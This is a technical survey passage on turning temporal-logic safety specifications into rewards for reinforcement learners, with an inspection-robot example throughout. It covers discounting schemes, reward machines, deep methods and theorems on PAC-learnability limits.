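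The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility. The fifth allows the value of a history to be split into rewards for single steps. Its factor acts as the discount factor and may differ from step to step, whereas Subramani and colleagues assume a constant factor below 1. This difference matters for safety because a varying factor lets a reward express the hazard half of the requirement without any guessing. If the robot receives −1 on entering the hazard zone, with a factor of 0 for that step and 1 for every other step, its expected total is minus the probability that it ever enters. The harder numbers in the robot example came from using a constant discount factor and from adding inspections and hazards.

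Abel and colleagues' same-direction task violates the fifth axiom, and giving the agent some memory of its past can repair the violation. Goals that violate the other axioms are harder to dismiss because safety engineers do state such goals. For example, a rule might require the robot to work as fast as possible while keeping the risk of a hazard at 0.5% or less. The shortcut breaks this rule, so the detour is better. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the robot must take the detour or may follow its own choice. Choosing the shortcut then gives an overall risk of only 0.5%, which the rule allows, and makes the robot faster on average. The preference has reversed, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that such constraints can also violate continuity.

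Giving safety absolute priority also violates continuity. Ten safe inspections are better than five, and five are better than a hazard, so continuity requires some mixture of ten inspections and a hazard to be exactly as good as five inspections. No such mixture exists if safety always comes first, because any chance of a hazard makes the mixture worse than five inspections, and without that chance it is better. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) accordingly warns that a reward function can encode only goals that contain no incomparable or incommensurable values.

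A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that nobody really gives safety absolute priority, since letting the robot leave its dock at all means accepting some risk. This is a strong answer for the everyday risks that people routinely accept. It is a weaker defence of hand-designed rewards, because a designer may not be able to find the correct penalty for unsafe behaviour even if one exists.

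### When every route carries some risk

The most serious objection to the formula is that a run can only satisfy it or violate it. Suppose again that each trip carries a 0.1% risk of a hazard on the detour and a 1% risk on the shortcut. Both routes then have satisfaction probability 0 over an endless run, as with the earlier one-in-a-billion risk, so the formula cannot rank them. Yet the chance of completing 100 trips without a hazard is about 90% on the detour and 37% on the shortcut. The difference is larger over equal times, because a robot on the shortcut makes 200 trips in the time it takes to make 100 on the detour, and the shortcut's chance falls to 13%.

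A reward function favors the detour here. With a reward of 1 per inspection, a penalty of 100 for the hazard and a discount factor of 0.99, the detour is worth about 21.4 and the shortcut about −0.3. The penalty was only approximate, but it still led to a better decision than the exact formula did.

This case is common, since no real route is perfectly safe. An engineer can leave very small risks out of the model, and the detour then has probability 1 again. But the engineer has in effect decided which risks count as zero, and that decision does not appear in the formula.

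A better reply is to limit the mission to a fixed number of trips. Over 100 trips, the detour has a 90% chance of staying safe, compared with 37% for the other route. The designer has to choose the number of trips, and the choice can change which route is safest. Suppose a third route has a 5% risk on the first trip and none afterwards. The detour is safer for missions of up to 51 trips, and the third route is safer for longer ones. Still, an operator can look up or decide the length of a mission, for example by using the time between two services. Versions of LTL with discounting also give degrees of satisfaction, but they bring back the discount factor.

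Another reply is to combine a formula with a reward. In the method of Kazemi and colleagues, the learner looks for the policy with the highest average reward among those with the highest satisfaction probability. This breaks the tie between safe routes of four, six and eight steps. But when every route is risky, all policies have a satisfaction probability of 0, so only the reward distinguishes them, and a reward of 1 per inspection leads the learner to choose the shortcut. The designer therefore has to limit the mission before adding the reward.

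Strict priority can also be too strict, because it would give up half of all inspections for a tiny improvement in safety. A designer can instead set a minimum level of safety, such as an 85% chance of a clean record over 100 trips, and ask for as many inspections as possible within it. The robot may then take the shortcut on six of the 100 trips. Somebody still has to choose both figures, but operators can discuss them and compare them with the plant's records, which is much harder to do with a penalty of 60 inspections.

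## Turning a specification into a reward that a learner can maximise

A designer who has chosen a formula still has to give the learner a reward to maximise. The model-checking algorithm that computes the maximum satisfaction probability needs the transition probabilities, but a learner has only samples. The designer also can't give a reward of 1 for every run that satisfies the formula, because no one can tell from a finite run whether the inspection robot will answer every future alarm. The reward therefore has to depend on something the learner can observe during a run, and the natural candidate is a visit to one of the automaton's accepting states.

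One alternative is to estimate the transition probabilities from samples and run the model checker on the estimates. *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that this requires storing a model of the whole system, which restricts the approach to small systems. Most of the work below is instead model-free. A typical algorithm is Q-learning, which keeps one estimate for each pair of state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for that step's state and action towards the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state.

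### Paying for every accepting visit

The simplest translation runs the automaton alongside the system, as in the product, and gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit, with an ordinary discount factor γ. In the robot example, each trip completed with no hazard so far counts as one accepting visit. After a hazard, the automaton stays in its sink and the rewards stop. At γ = 0.99, always taking the detour has a value of about 24.4 and always taking the shortcut about 32.7, so the learner prefers the shortcut, even though it satisfies the specification with probability 0.

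Raising γ above 0.995 reverses the order here, but this doesn't work in general. Suppose the robot can risk the hazard zone once, with a 1% chance of straying, to reach a part of the plant where every later trip takes two steps and is safe. Taking this risk earns more than 1.98 times as much as the detour at any discount factor, but satisfies the formula with probability 0.99 instead of 1. The reward depends on how often accepting visits happen, while the formula only requires that they never stop. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a policy that guarantees an accepting step every ten steps with one that accepts at every step but has a 50% chance of never accepting. The first is more likely to satisfy the formula, but its average reward is 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the second.

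### Earlier schemes based on Rabin pairs

In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues introduced the first model-free scheme for omega-regular objectives, which used a deterministic Rabin automaton. For each Rabin pair, it penalises visits to states that a run may visit only finitely often and rewards visits to those it must visit infinitely often. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then for at least one pair, every optimal policy also does so when the penalty and discount factor are large enough.

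Hahn and colleagues refute this with a four-cell grid. The robot starts in one corner and can either rest or go. Going takes it to the other cell in its row with probability p, and otherwise to the other cell in its column. Either cell next to the start is an acceptable place to stay forever, and the opposite corner is forbidden. The formula is (FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G¬b, where g₀ and g₁ mark the acceptable cells and b marks the forbidden one. The robot satisfies the formula with probability 1 if it goes once and then rests forever.

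However, each Rabin pair rewards staying in only one of the two acceptable cells. With the reward for g₀, a robot that lands on g₁ moves on and tries again, and may hit the forbidden corner on the way. It reaches g₀ with probability 1/(2 − p). With the reward for g₁, it reaches g₁ with probability 1/(1 + p). For p = 1/2 both probabilities are 2/3, so the learner loses a third of its chance of success whichever pair the designer picks.

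A Büchi condition has only one set to visit, so there is no pair to pick, but this alone doesn't make a reward scheme correct. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* that a later scheme, which gave a constant reward at the accepting states of a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and used a constant discount factor, also turned out to be flawed.

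### Ending the run at random

The reduction that Hahn and colleagues propose keeps the Büchi condition but changes what earns the reward:

1. Translate the formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton of the kind that gives correct probabilities in the product.
2. Run the automaton alongside the system, and offer the learner each of the automaton's jumps as an extra action.
3. Choose a number ζ between 0 and 1. At every accepting visit, end the run with probability 1 − ζ, and otherwise let it continue as usual.
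4. Pay 1 if the run ends in this way and 0 for everything else, without discounting.

The value of a policy is now the probability that its run ends at an accepting visit. A run that would otherwise have infinitely many accepting visits continues past the first n with probability ζⁿ, which tends to 0, so it ends and receives a reward of 1 with probability 1. A run with only k accepting visits receives this reward with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is at most k(1 − ζ). The value can therefore overestimate the satisfaction probability, but by at most 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting visits before the run settles into a set of states it never leaves.

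The training software can itself toss the coin for step 3, so the method needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. *Alternating Good-for-MDP Automata* (2022) explains that the proofs rely on end components but that the learner never has to identify them.

For the robot that always takes the shortcut, let v be the value. A trip fails with probability 1%, and the robot then earns nothing. With probability 99% it completes the trip, and either the run ends with a reward of 1 or the robot faces the same choice again. So

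v = 0.99[(1 − ζ) + ζv], which gives v = 0.99(1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ)

The true satisfaction probability is 0 for the shortcut and 1 for the detour.

| ζ | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour | Average steps before the detour pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.999 | 0.09 | 1 | 4,000 |

The detour has the higher value at every ζ. Hahn and colleagues prove that when some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, such policies always have the highest value, because only they have value 1.

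### The choice of ζ

When no policy is certain to satisfy the formula, too small a ζ can make the learner choose the wrong policy. Suppose the detour is closed and the only alternative to the shortcut has a 5% risk on the first trip and none afterwards. This alternative satisfies the formula with probability 0.95, and its value is also 0.95 at every ζ. At ζ = 0.8 the shortcut has a value of 0.952, so the learner chooses it even though it eventually fails with probability 1. Any ζ above 0.81 corrects this. If the shortcut's risk were 0.1% per trip instead of 1%, ζ would have to be above 0.98.

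Hahn and colleagues prove that a sufficient threshold always exists. Any ζ that satisfies (1 − ζ)f < δ is enough, where f is the largest expected number of accepting visits before a run settles, over all memoryless policies for the product, and δ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. Both f and δ depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know, so the designer has to guess ζ instead of a penalty. This is easier because raising ζ never makes the reward less faithful to the formula, whereas raising the penalty may keep the robot at its dock.

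A high ζ makes the reward late and rare. Training is usually split into episodes with a fixed number of steps, each starting again from the beginning. In an episode of 1,000 steps, the detour robot completes 250 trips, which gives it a 92% chance of receiving its reward at ζ = 0.99 but only a 22% chance at ζ = 0.999. Early in training the robot also wanders into the hazard zone, and at that stage it learns nothing about the value of good behaviour from most episodes.

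A low ζ causes trouble too, even where the theory permits it. Hahn and colleagues tested a model with two long chains of states. The first has accepting visits all along it but ends in a part with none. The second has none along the way but ends in a part where they continue forever. The second chain has the higher value at every ζ, but the difference can be tiny. If the first chain contains 20 accepting visits, it is worth 0.999999 at ζ = 0.5. After 20,000 episodes of Q-learning at low values of ζ, the learner gave the chains equal values and chose between them at random, which satisfied the formula half the time. As they raised ζ, the learner switched abruptly to the correct policy. On 21 small models, with between 3 and 122 states, the method found the correct maximum probability each time, which they confirmed using a model checker with full access to the model. In 19 of these models,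 the maximum was 1.

A fixed ζ can also be read as describing a mission that ends after a random number of inspections, 1/(1 − ζ) on average. The value is then the probability of finishing without a hazard. This is useful when every route carries some risk and every policy satisfies the formula with probability 0. With a 0.1% risk on each detour trip and 1% on each shortcut trip, ζ = 0.99 gives a value of 0.91 for the detour and 0.50 for the shortcut. The designer can choose ζ from the length of the mission, which is easier to justify than making it as large as training allows.

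### Paying earlier without changing the ranking

*Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2020) partly remedies the late reward. It keeps the random ending but gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit, whether or not the run ends there. Each visit ends the run with the same probability, 1 − ζ, so the expected total reward is the old value divided by 1 − ζ. At ζ = 0.99, the detour has a value of 100 and the shortcut about 50. The ranking of policies is unchanged, but the robot now receives its first reward after its first inspection.

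The designer can also leave out the random ending and give a reward of ζⁱ at an accepting visit that follows i earlier ones, which has the same expected total. This is ordinary discounting, except that the discount applies only when the learner receives a reward. Driving time is not discounted, so a detour of 600 steps has the same value as one of four. This removes the error in the naive scheme, which rewarded the shortcut for being quick.

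### Two discount factors

Bozkurt and colleagues get a similar result with two discount factors. An accepting state pays 1 − γ_B and multiplies later rewards by γ_B. Every other state pays nothing and multiplies later rewards by γ, which is closer to 1. They prove that the value of every policy tends to its satisfaction probability as γ approaches 1, provided that γ_B also approaches 1 but much more slowly, so that

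(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) → 0

The robot example shows why the condition matters. With the paper's settings of γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the detour has a value of 0.997 and the shortcut 0.50, nearly the same as with ζ = 0.99. If both factors are 0.99, the detour has a value of 0.24 and the shortcut 0.33. The scheme is then ordinary discounting, which gives the shortcut the higher value because it reaches accepting states more often.

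Bozkurt and colleagues tested the scheme with 100,000 episodes of Q-learning on grids where the robot slips sideways 20% of the time. In one task, the robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. It learned to avoid the shortest route, which carried a 20% risk. In another, a nursery robot had to keep checking on a baby and returning to its charger, stay out of a danger zone, and notify an adult if the baby woke. The automaton for this task had 47 states and the product had 940. The learned policy did what the formula required.

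The single-parameter scheme does not discount ordinary steps, but discounting them helps Q-learning converge to the correct values. Q-learning adjusts each estimate using other estimates, and without a discount some sets of wrong estimates are consistent with each other. Several later methods set γ = 1, and Xuan and colleagues show what can go wrong with a three-state example. From the start state, one action leads to an accepting state that repeats forever and the other to a non-accepting state that repeats forever. The learner's equation for the value of the non-accepting state is V = V, which any number satisfies. If the learner's estimate happens to be 2, it chooses this state over the accepting one, whose value is 1.

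The robot's hazard sink creates the same problem. They prove that the equation has a unique solution, and that it is the correct one, if the estimates are 0 in every set of states that a run never leaves and that contains no accepting state. A learner that stores its estimates in a table can start them all at 0, which is enough in the three-state example. Starting at 0 is less reliable with a neural network, because updating the estimate for one state also shifts the estimates for others.

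### Long-run averages and reward machines

All the schemes so far have a parameter whose safe value depends on the unknown environment. A limit-average reward, which scores a policy by its long-run average reward per step, has no discount factor to choose. In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) ask whether one can compute such a reward from the states, actions, labels and automaton alone. For any transition probabilities, every policy with the highest average reward must also have the highest probability of satisfying the specification.

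They first show that no reward that depends only on the current step can do this. Their example is a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. One visit makes no difference to an average over infinitely many steps, so a car that visits once and then drives on forever gets the same average as one that never visits. A reward machine, which has finite memory, solves this example with one state each for no visits, one visit, and more than one. It gives a reward of 1 at each step while the count is one.

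The general construction is easiest to follow if the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The reward machine tracks the automaton's state. In every winning part of the product, it fixes one action for each state so that following these actions forever satisfies the formula. It gives a reward of 1 for each step spent there, but if the learner ever deviates from these actions, every later reward is 0. For the robot, this part is the detour loop, so always taking the detour has an average reward of 1. Taking the shortcut ten times and the detour from then on has an average reward of 0, although it satisfies the formula with probability 0.90. This is harmless because a policy's average reward never exceeds its satisfaction probability, and for every policy there is another whose average reward is at least as high as the first policy's satisfaction probability.

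Fixing the actions closes a loophole. If the robot could also wait on the second leg of the detour, a machine that gave a reward of 1 for every step in the winning part would reward it for waiting there forever with an alarm unanswered.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine also records every transition seen so far and recomputes the winning parts whenever a new one appears. The result holds without prior knowledge of the environment, but the machine can be exponentially large. The robot's small product has 19 transitions, so there are more than half a million possible records.

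Le and colleagues then show how to learn from such a reward. In round k, the algorithm solves a discounted problem with discount factor 1 − 1/k, to within 1/k of the best value, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and from some round on every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. The proof gives no bound on when that happens. Their result settles two open questions, but the general construction is hard to use in practice because of its exponential size.

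### Learning without resets

Kazemi and colleagues study a learner that is never reset. They accept only absolutely live specifications, meaning that a run that satisfies the specification still does so after any finite prefix is added to its start. This restriction allows a much smaller reward machine. They also assume that, for any two states, some policy can take the system from one to the other. Under these two conditions, the maximum probability of satisfying the specification is either 0 or 1.

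A reward of 1 for every accepting step works here, although it failed in general because a policy could risk permanent failure to collect rewards faster. Here no failure is permanent. The remaining difficulty is that the automaton can get stuck even when the system can't. Once an automaton for FG p ∨ FG¬p has taken the branch for "p forever", it can never switch to the other branch. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that returns the automaton to its start state and incurs a penalty. The penalty has to be high enough that resetting forever is never worthwhile, and how high again depends on the environment. In their tests, a penalty of 1 was enough for eight of ten benchmarks, while one needed 150.

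The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, estimates the average reward per step along with the value of each action, and subtracts that average from each reward. For comparison, Kazemi and colleagues also ran Q-learning without resets, using either the ζ reduction or the two-discount scheme. They tried 200 random settings of each method on each benchmark, for ten million steps each. Some settings of the new method reached probability 1 on every benchmark, while on many benchmarks no setting of either earlier method succeeded.

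When the earlier methods could reset the system, the advantage mostly disappeared. The new method was the fastest on three of the ten benchmarks and tied on a fourth. Four of the results, with all settings tuned by hand, show the range:

| Benchmark | States in the product | Kazemi and colleagues, no resets | ζ reduction, with resets | Two discounts, with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 s | 20.23 s | 9.88 s |
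| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 s | 1.12 s | 1.02 s |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 s | 3.45 s | 3.09 s |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 s | 3.94 s | 2.33 s |

The method is thus a good choice if resets are impossible, but there is little reason to prefer it in a simulator. It also can't handle G¬h. An engineer could use a shield to block the shortcut and apply the method to GF s, the requirement to keep inspecting. The method assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which is false here because the robot never returns to its dock. However, Kazemi and colleagues extend their result to such systems for specifications like GF s, whose truth doesn't depend on any finite beginning of a run.

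### A formula first and a reward second

Kazemi and colleagues give satisfying a formula priority over collecting an ordinary reward by adding one bit of memory to the reward machine. While the bit is 0, the learner collects the ordinary reward. At each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β, and the learner then receives a reduced reward until it makes an accepting step, which resets the bit to 0. In effect, the learner mostly pursues the ordinary reward but must show at random times that it can still satisfy the formula.

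With a small enough β and large enough penalties, the resulting policy satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability and comes as close as desired to the best average reward, though it may never reach it. In one example, a system has to visit state A infinitely often but earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends in state B. Staying in B for k steps between visits gives an average of k/(k + 2). The average reaches 1 only if k grows without bound, which requires unlimited memory.

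A safety engineer would probably not want that optimum. If A is the robot's charger, the best policy returns to it at ever longer intervals, which satisfies GF c but would drain any real battery. With a fixed β, the robot at least keeps returning at a steady average rate.

In seven case studies with 2 to 28 states, the learned policies satisfied the formula with probability 1, and training took two seconds or less. The average reward was within 0.005 of the optimum in six studies and 0.1 below it in the seventh.

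### Neural networks and formulas they haven't seen

The systems above are small enough for the learner's estimates to fit in a table. Larger systems need neural networks, which make sparse reward a more serious obstacle and weaken the convergence guarantees. Much recent work also has the harder goal of training one policy that can follow a new formula without further training.

*DeepLTL* (2024) trains such a policy and tests it on several kinds of formula, including safety, recurrence and persistence. A typical task is F(p₁ ∧ F(p₂ ∧ F p₃)), which requires the agent to reach three places in order. An earlier method, LTL2Action, rewrites the formula after every step to keep only what remains to be done, and gives a reward when nothing remains. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) explains that this can't work for endless tasks, because a formula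 like GF c never reduces to "true" and so the learner never receives a positive reward. For such tasks, the paper instead counts the accepting cycles the agent completes in 1,000 steps.

Formulas not seen in training remain difficult. *One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) reports that one earlier method's success rate fell from 0.90 to 0.82 on one group of more complex formulas and from 0.94 to 0.70 on another, because the formulas' automata were unlike those in training. The paper's own method, GenZ-LTL, gives the policy only the current subgoal, which is more likely to resemble one from training.

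*SpecRLBench* (2026) tested LTL2Action, DeepLTL, GenZ-LTL and two other methods on a common benchmark. Performance dropped on formulas with new automaton structures or longer sequences of subgoals. Most methods also violated their safety constraints much more often on endless tasks than on finite ones, which is more worrying for the inspection robot. Some increase is expected over a longer run, but endless tasks are the ones for which engineers need omega-regular specifications, so success on short tasks is weak evidence of whether a policy is fit to run a plant.

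### Learning the automaton's memory

Other deep methods train a policy for one fixed formula and use the formula's automaton to make the reward less sparse. CyclER rewards the learner for progress towards completing an accepting cycle. LCER reuses each recorded step as if the automaton had been in its other states, so one run of the plant provides experience for several stages of the task. Both need the automaton, which can be very large.

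*Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (Brozovich, Zhang and Ying, 2026) replaces the automaton with a neural network, the predictor, which reads the history so far and estimates the probability that the current policy will satisfy the specification. A second network, the actor, chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features. To predict well, the predictor has to keep track of which parts of the task are already done, which the automaton's state would otherwise record. Because success is rare at first, training gives exponentially more weight to runs with higher rewards.

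The features provably identify the automaton's state if any two automaton states lead to clearly different chances of success and the predictor is accurate enough to tell them apart. This assumption is demanding because a new policy that almost never succeeds has a chance of success close to 0 in every state, which leaves the predictor little to distinguish at the stage when the features would help the actor most.

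Their main test resembles the inspection robot's task. A simulated four-legged robot must keep visiting a blue and a purple landmark, follow every visit to an orange one with a visit to a yellow one, and never enter a red area or collide with a second robot. Over five training runs, the actor-predictor method reached an average reward of 0.091, compared with 0.072 for CyclER and 0.057 for LCER, but converged the slowest. A simple classifier recovered the true automaton state from the predictor's memory with 99.6% accuracy. The rewards are evidence of better learning, but Brozovich and colleagues do not report how often the robot broke a safety rule, so the result does not show whether it behaved more safely.

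The method can also learn tasks that no finite automaton recognises. In a grid world, the agent had to complete one errand n times and then another n times, with a higher reward for larger n. Four of five training runs reached n = 9, and the fifth got stuck at n = 1. CyclER, using a 137-state automaton that could count to 15, reached n = 2.

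## What a learner can and cannot guarantee for long-run specifications

For most LTL formulas, no number of training samples fixed in advance can guarantee a good policy in every environment. Yang and colleagues proved this for all learning algorithms, so a better way of translating the formula into rewards can't remove the limit.

### The guarantee and the theorem

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The user chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. The algorithm takes N samples of the environment's transitions and returns a policy. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's satisfaction probability is within ε of the best possible. Suppose ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the best policy always satisfies the formula. Then at least 95% of training runs must produce a policy that satisfies it with probability 0.9 or more.

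The number N may depend on the formula and may grow polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions. It must not depend on the transition probabilities, because the learner doesn't know them. Algorithms with this guarantee exist for discounted rewards.

Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable in this sense exactly when it is finitary, meaning that for some fixed H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the formula holds. This excludes both parts of the robot's requirement, G¬h and G(a → F s).

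Finitary formulas are learnable because they reduce to an ordinary reward problem. The learner runs an automaton alongside the system and receives a reward of 1 if the automaton has accepted by step H. Existing algorithms already provide PAC guarantees for rewards over a fixed number of steps.

### Two environments that look the same

The proof for the other formulas starts with an environment of three states: Start, Goal and Trap. The formula is F goal. At Start the agent can press one of two buttons. One leads to Goal with probability p, the other leads to Trap with probability p, and otherwise the agent stays at Start. A second environment is identical except that the buttons are swapped. In both, pressing the right button until something happens reaches Goal with probability 1. The argument has four steps:

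1. Any policy's chances of success in the two environments add up to 1, because the press that finally leaves Start leads to Goal in one and to Trap in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is good enough in both.
2. Until the learner observes a transition out of Start, its data look the same in both environments. The policy it returns on such data is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of them.
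3. The chance that N samples contain no such transition is at least (1 − p)^N. In one of the environments, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)^N.
4. This must be at most δ, so N ≥ log(2δ)/log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.05, the learner needs at least about 2,300 samples if p = 0.001 and about 2.3 million if p = 0.000001. Since p is unknown and can be even smaller, no fixed number of samples is enough. The bound holds even if the learner can sample any action in any state and has unlimited computing power.

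The inspection robot would face the same problem with two similar corridors, one safe and one with a chance p per trip of leading into the hazard zone. Always using the safe corridor satisfies G¬h with probability 1, while always using the other satisfies it with probability 0. However many clean trips the robot has made through both, p may be so small that the robot still cannot tell which corridor is safe.

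To extend the proof to every non-finitary formula, Yang and colleagues show that each has an infinite trace whose finite prefixes never settle whether the formula is satisfied. For both G¬h and F s, ∅^ω is such a trace. It satisfies G¬h and violates F s, but after any number of steps an h would violate G¬h and an s would satisfy F s. They then label the states so that staying at Start produces the undecided part of such a trace, Goal produces a satisfying continuation, and Trap produces a violating one. Learning to satisfy the formula in these environments is then equivalent to learning to reach Goal.

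### The experiment

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 algorithms, each combining one of five existing reward translations with one of three learning rules (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). One test used the two-button environment with five values of p from 0.1 to 0.001, and between 10 and 100,000 samples. With ε fixed at 0.1, they repeated each setting until they could estimate how often training produced a good enough policy.

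For every p, the success rate rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples grew, but it rose later for smaller p. As p shrinks, the number of samples needed for a 90% success rate grows at a rate the paper describes as exponential. The theoretical minimum grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to 1/p. The task was hard partly because training restarted from Start every ten steps, so at p = 0.001 only about one episode in a hundred left that state. A second test, on a grid with trap cells, gave similar results.

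The experiment shows that the dependence on p appears at ordinary probabilities and sample sizes, though it can't confirm a theorem about all algorithms. An engineer who doesn't know p can't tell which of the curves applies to the training.

### Limits on translating formulas into rewards

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved a related result in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They showed that no PAC algorithm covers all safety specifications, and that none covers all reachability specifications, which require reaching some target state. Yang and colleagues' theorem is stronger because it rules out a PAC algorithm for each non-finitary formula individually.

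The 2021 framework also shows why discounted rewards can't replace these formulas. Suppose a robot must reach its dock, either through a door that works almost every time but otherwise traps it, or by a lift that always comes eventually. A translation has to fix the rewards and the discount factor without knowing the probabilities. Arriving at once must give a higher reward than never arriving, by some margin, in case the door always works and the lift never comes. But discounting makes everything after some step t negligible. If the lift almost never comes within t steps, taking it gives about the same reward as never arriving, so the door gives a higher expected reward. Under the formula, the lift is the better choice because it succeeds with probability 1. The same argument applies to rewards that depend on the robot's whole history.

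A long-run average reward avoids the problem for safety and reachability. For GF b, however, Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine that reads only the labels works in every environment, because b can recur forever but so rarely that it hardly affects the average. The construction in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* works because its reward machine also reads the states and actions.

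Even a translation whose optimal policy is correct may not be enough, since a learner usually finds only a nearly optimal policy. Discounted rewards are robust, meaning that if a model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the best policy for the model is still nearly the best in reality. LTL lacks this property, as the earlier example of a one-in-a-billion risk shows. Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of safety into a robust reward ensures that a nearly optimal policy for the reward is nearly optimal for the formula. Their proof covers translations that take at most one real step for each step of the translated problem.

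The translations in current use do not contradict these results because each has a parameter whose safe value depends on the unknown probabilities. Yang and colleagues conjectured that the reward itself is PAC-learnable once the parameter is fixed. For the two-discount scheme of Bozkurt and colleagues, this follows from a theorem in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023). The theorem covers any objective that a program can compute to any desired precision from a long enough prefix of the run, and the two-discount scheme meets this condition because it discounts every step.

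The conjecture fails for the scheme that ends the run at random after accepting visits, because that scheme doesn't discount ordinary steps. In the two-button environment, a policy's value under that scheme is exactly its chance of reaching Goal, so the original counterexample applies at every setting. Where the conjecture does hold, the guarantee is for the reward at that setting, which may rank policies differently from the formula.

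### How much the theorem rules out

The theorem concerns a guarantee that must hold in all environments after a number of samples fixed in advance. It doesn't imply that learning fails in any particular environment, and in the two-button experiment learning succeeded at every p given enough samples. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that existing algorithms work well in practice, even with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning easier.

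The same counterexamples rule out PAC guarantees for undiscounted average reward, because a long-run average can also depend entirely on a rare transition.

Discounted rewards allow a PAC guarantee only because they give little weight to rare and distant events. Suppose the robot on a four-step route earns 1 per inspection and incurs a penalty of 100 for the hazard, with a discount factor of 0.99. A risk of one in a million per trip lowers the route's value from about 24.378 to 24.375. A learner with a tolerance of 0.01 may therefore choose this route over a perfectly safe one and still meet the guarantee. Ignoring such a small risk may be sensible, but it means that the PAC guarantee for rewards is no evidence that the learner has found the rare hazards.

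### Fixing the horizon

The simplest way to recover the guarantee is to make the formula finitary, for example by requiring no hazard in the first 1,000 steps. A risk of one in a million per step then changes the satisfaction probability by at most 0.1%, so a learner with a tolerance of 1% doesn't need to discover it. Such a formula needs one term per step in plain LTL, but researchers have designed shorter notations for bounded requirements.

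A designer who sets a finite horizon gives up any claim about what happens after it, and long horizons require many samples. Yang and colleagues' sample bound has one term that grows with H³ and another that grows with H⁴, where H is the horizon length, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps multiplies the bound by at least a thousand. A finite horizon is still probably the best option for a machine with a known service interval.

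A weaker alternative is for the algorithm to report whatever tolerance it has achieved when time runs out. Yang and colleagues point out that the reported tolerance can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

### Knowing something about the environment

The guarantee also returns if the engineer knows a lower bound p_min on every nonzero transition probability. The learner can then conclude from enough samples that a transition doesn't exist. If p_min is 1%, a hazard in a corridor has less than a 5% chance of going unseen in 299 trips. If p_min is one in a million, the same confidence takes about three million trips. But the guarantee fails if the true minimum is smaller than the engineer assumed, and the rarest events in a safety-critical system are usually the least understood.

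Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, replace p_min with a measure of how quickly a system reaches its long-run behaviour. The ε-recurrence time T of a fixed policy is the smallest number of steps within which a run has probability at least 1 − ε of entering a set of states that it never leaves and visiting every state in that set twice. For an MDP, T is the largest recurrence time over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

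Given T, their algorithm works on the product of the system and the automaton:

1. It counts transitions, and treats a state-action pair as known after k samples.
2. It builds a model in which every unknown pair leads straight to success, and computes the best policy for this model. The optimism draws the policy towards unknown pairs.
3. It runs the policy for T steps, updates the counts and repeats.
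4. It stops when every pair that can come up within T steps is known.

With a suitable k, the final policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the current policy is more than 9ε below the optimum on at most about |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴ steps, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

In one test, an agent on a small grid had to keep visiting two cells while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, and T was 19. With ε = 1/20 and δ = 1/10, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each state-action pair, and training took about 40 minutes. Every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal, although the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.3. They conclude that k may be larger than necessary. In a second test, much smaller values were usually enough.

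The method still needs T, which is as hard to know as p_min. In the two-button environment with ε = 0.05, T is about 3,000 if p = 0.001 and about three million if p = 0.000001. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound on T in terms of p_min, but it is very loose. For the grid, where the smallest probability is 0.2, the bound is more than 20 billion steps, while the true value is 19.

### Discounting the logic

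*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the grammar of LTL but attaches a discount factor λ below 1 to each temporal operator, so a trace gets a value between 0 and 1. F_λ p has value λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and G_λ p has value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. The learner therefore tries to succeed early and, if it can't avoid failing, to fail late. Distant events hardly affect the value, so PAC algorithms exist for every formula of this logic.

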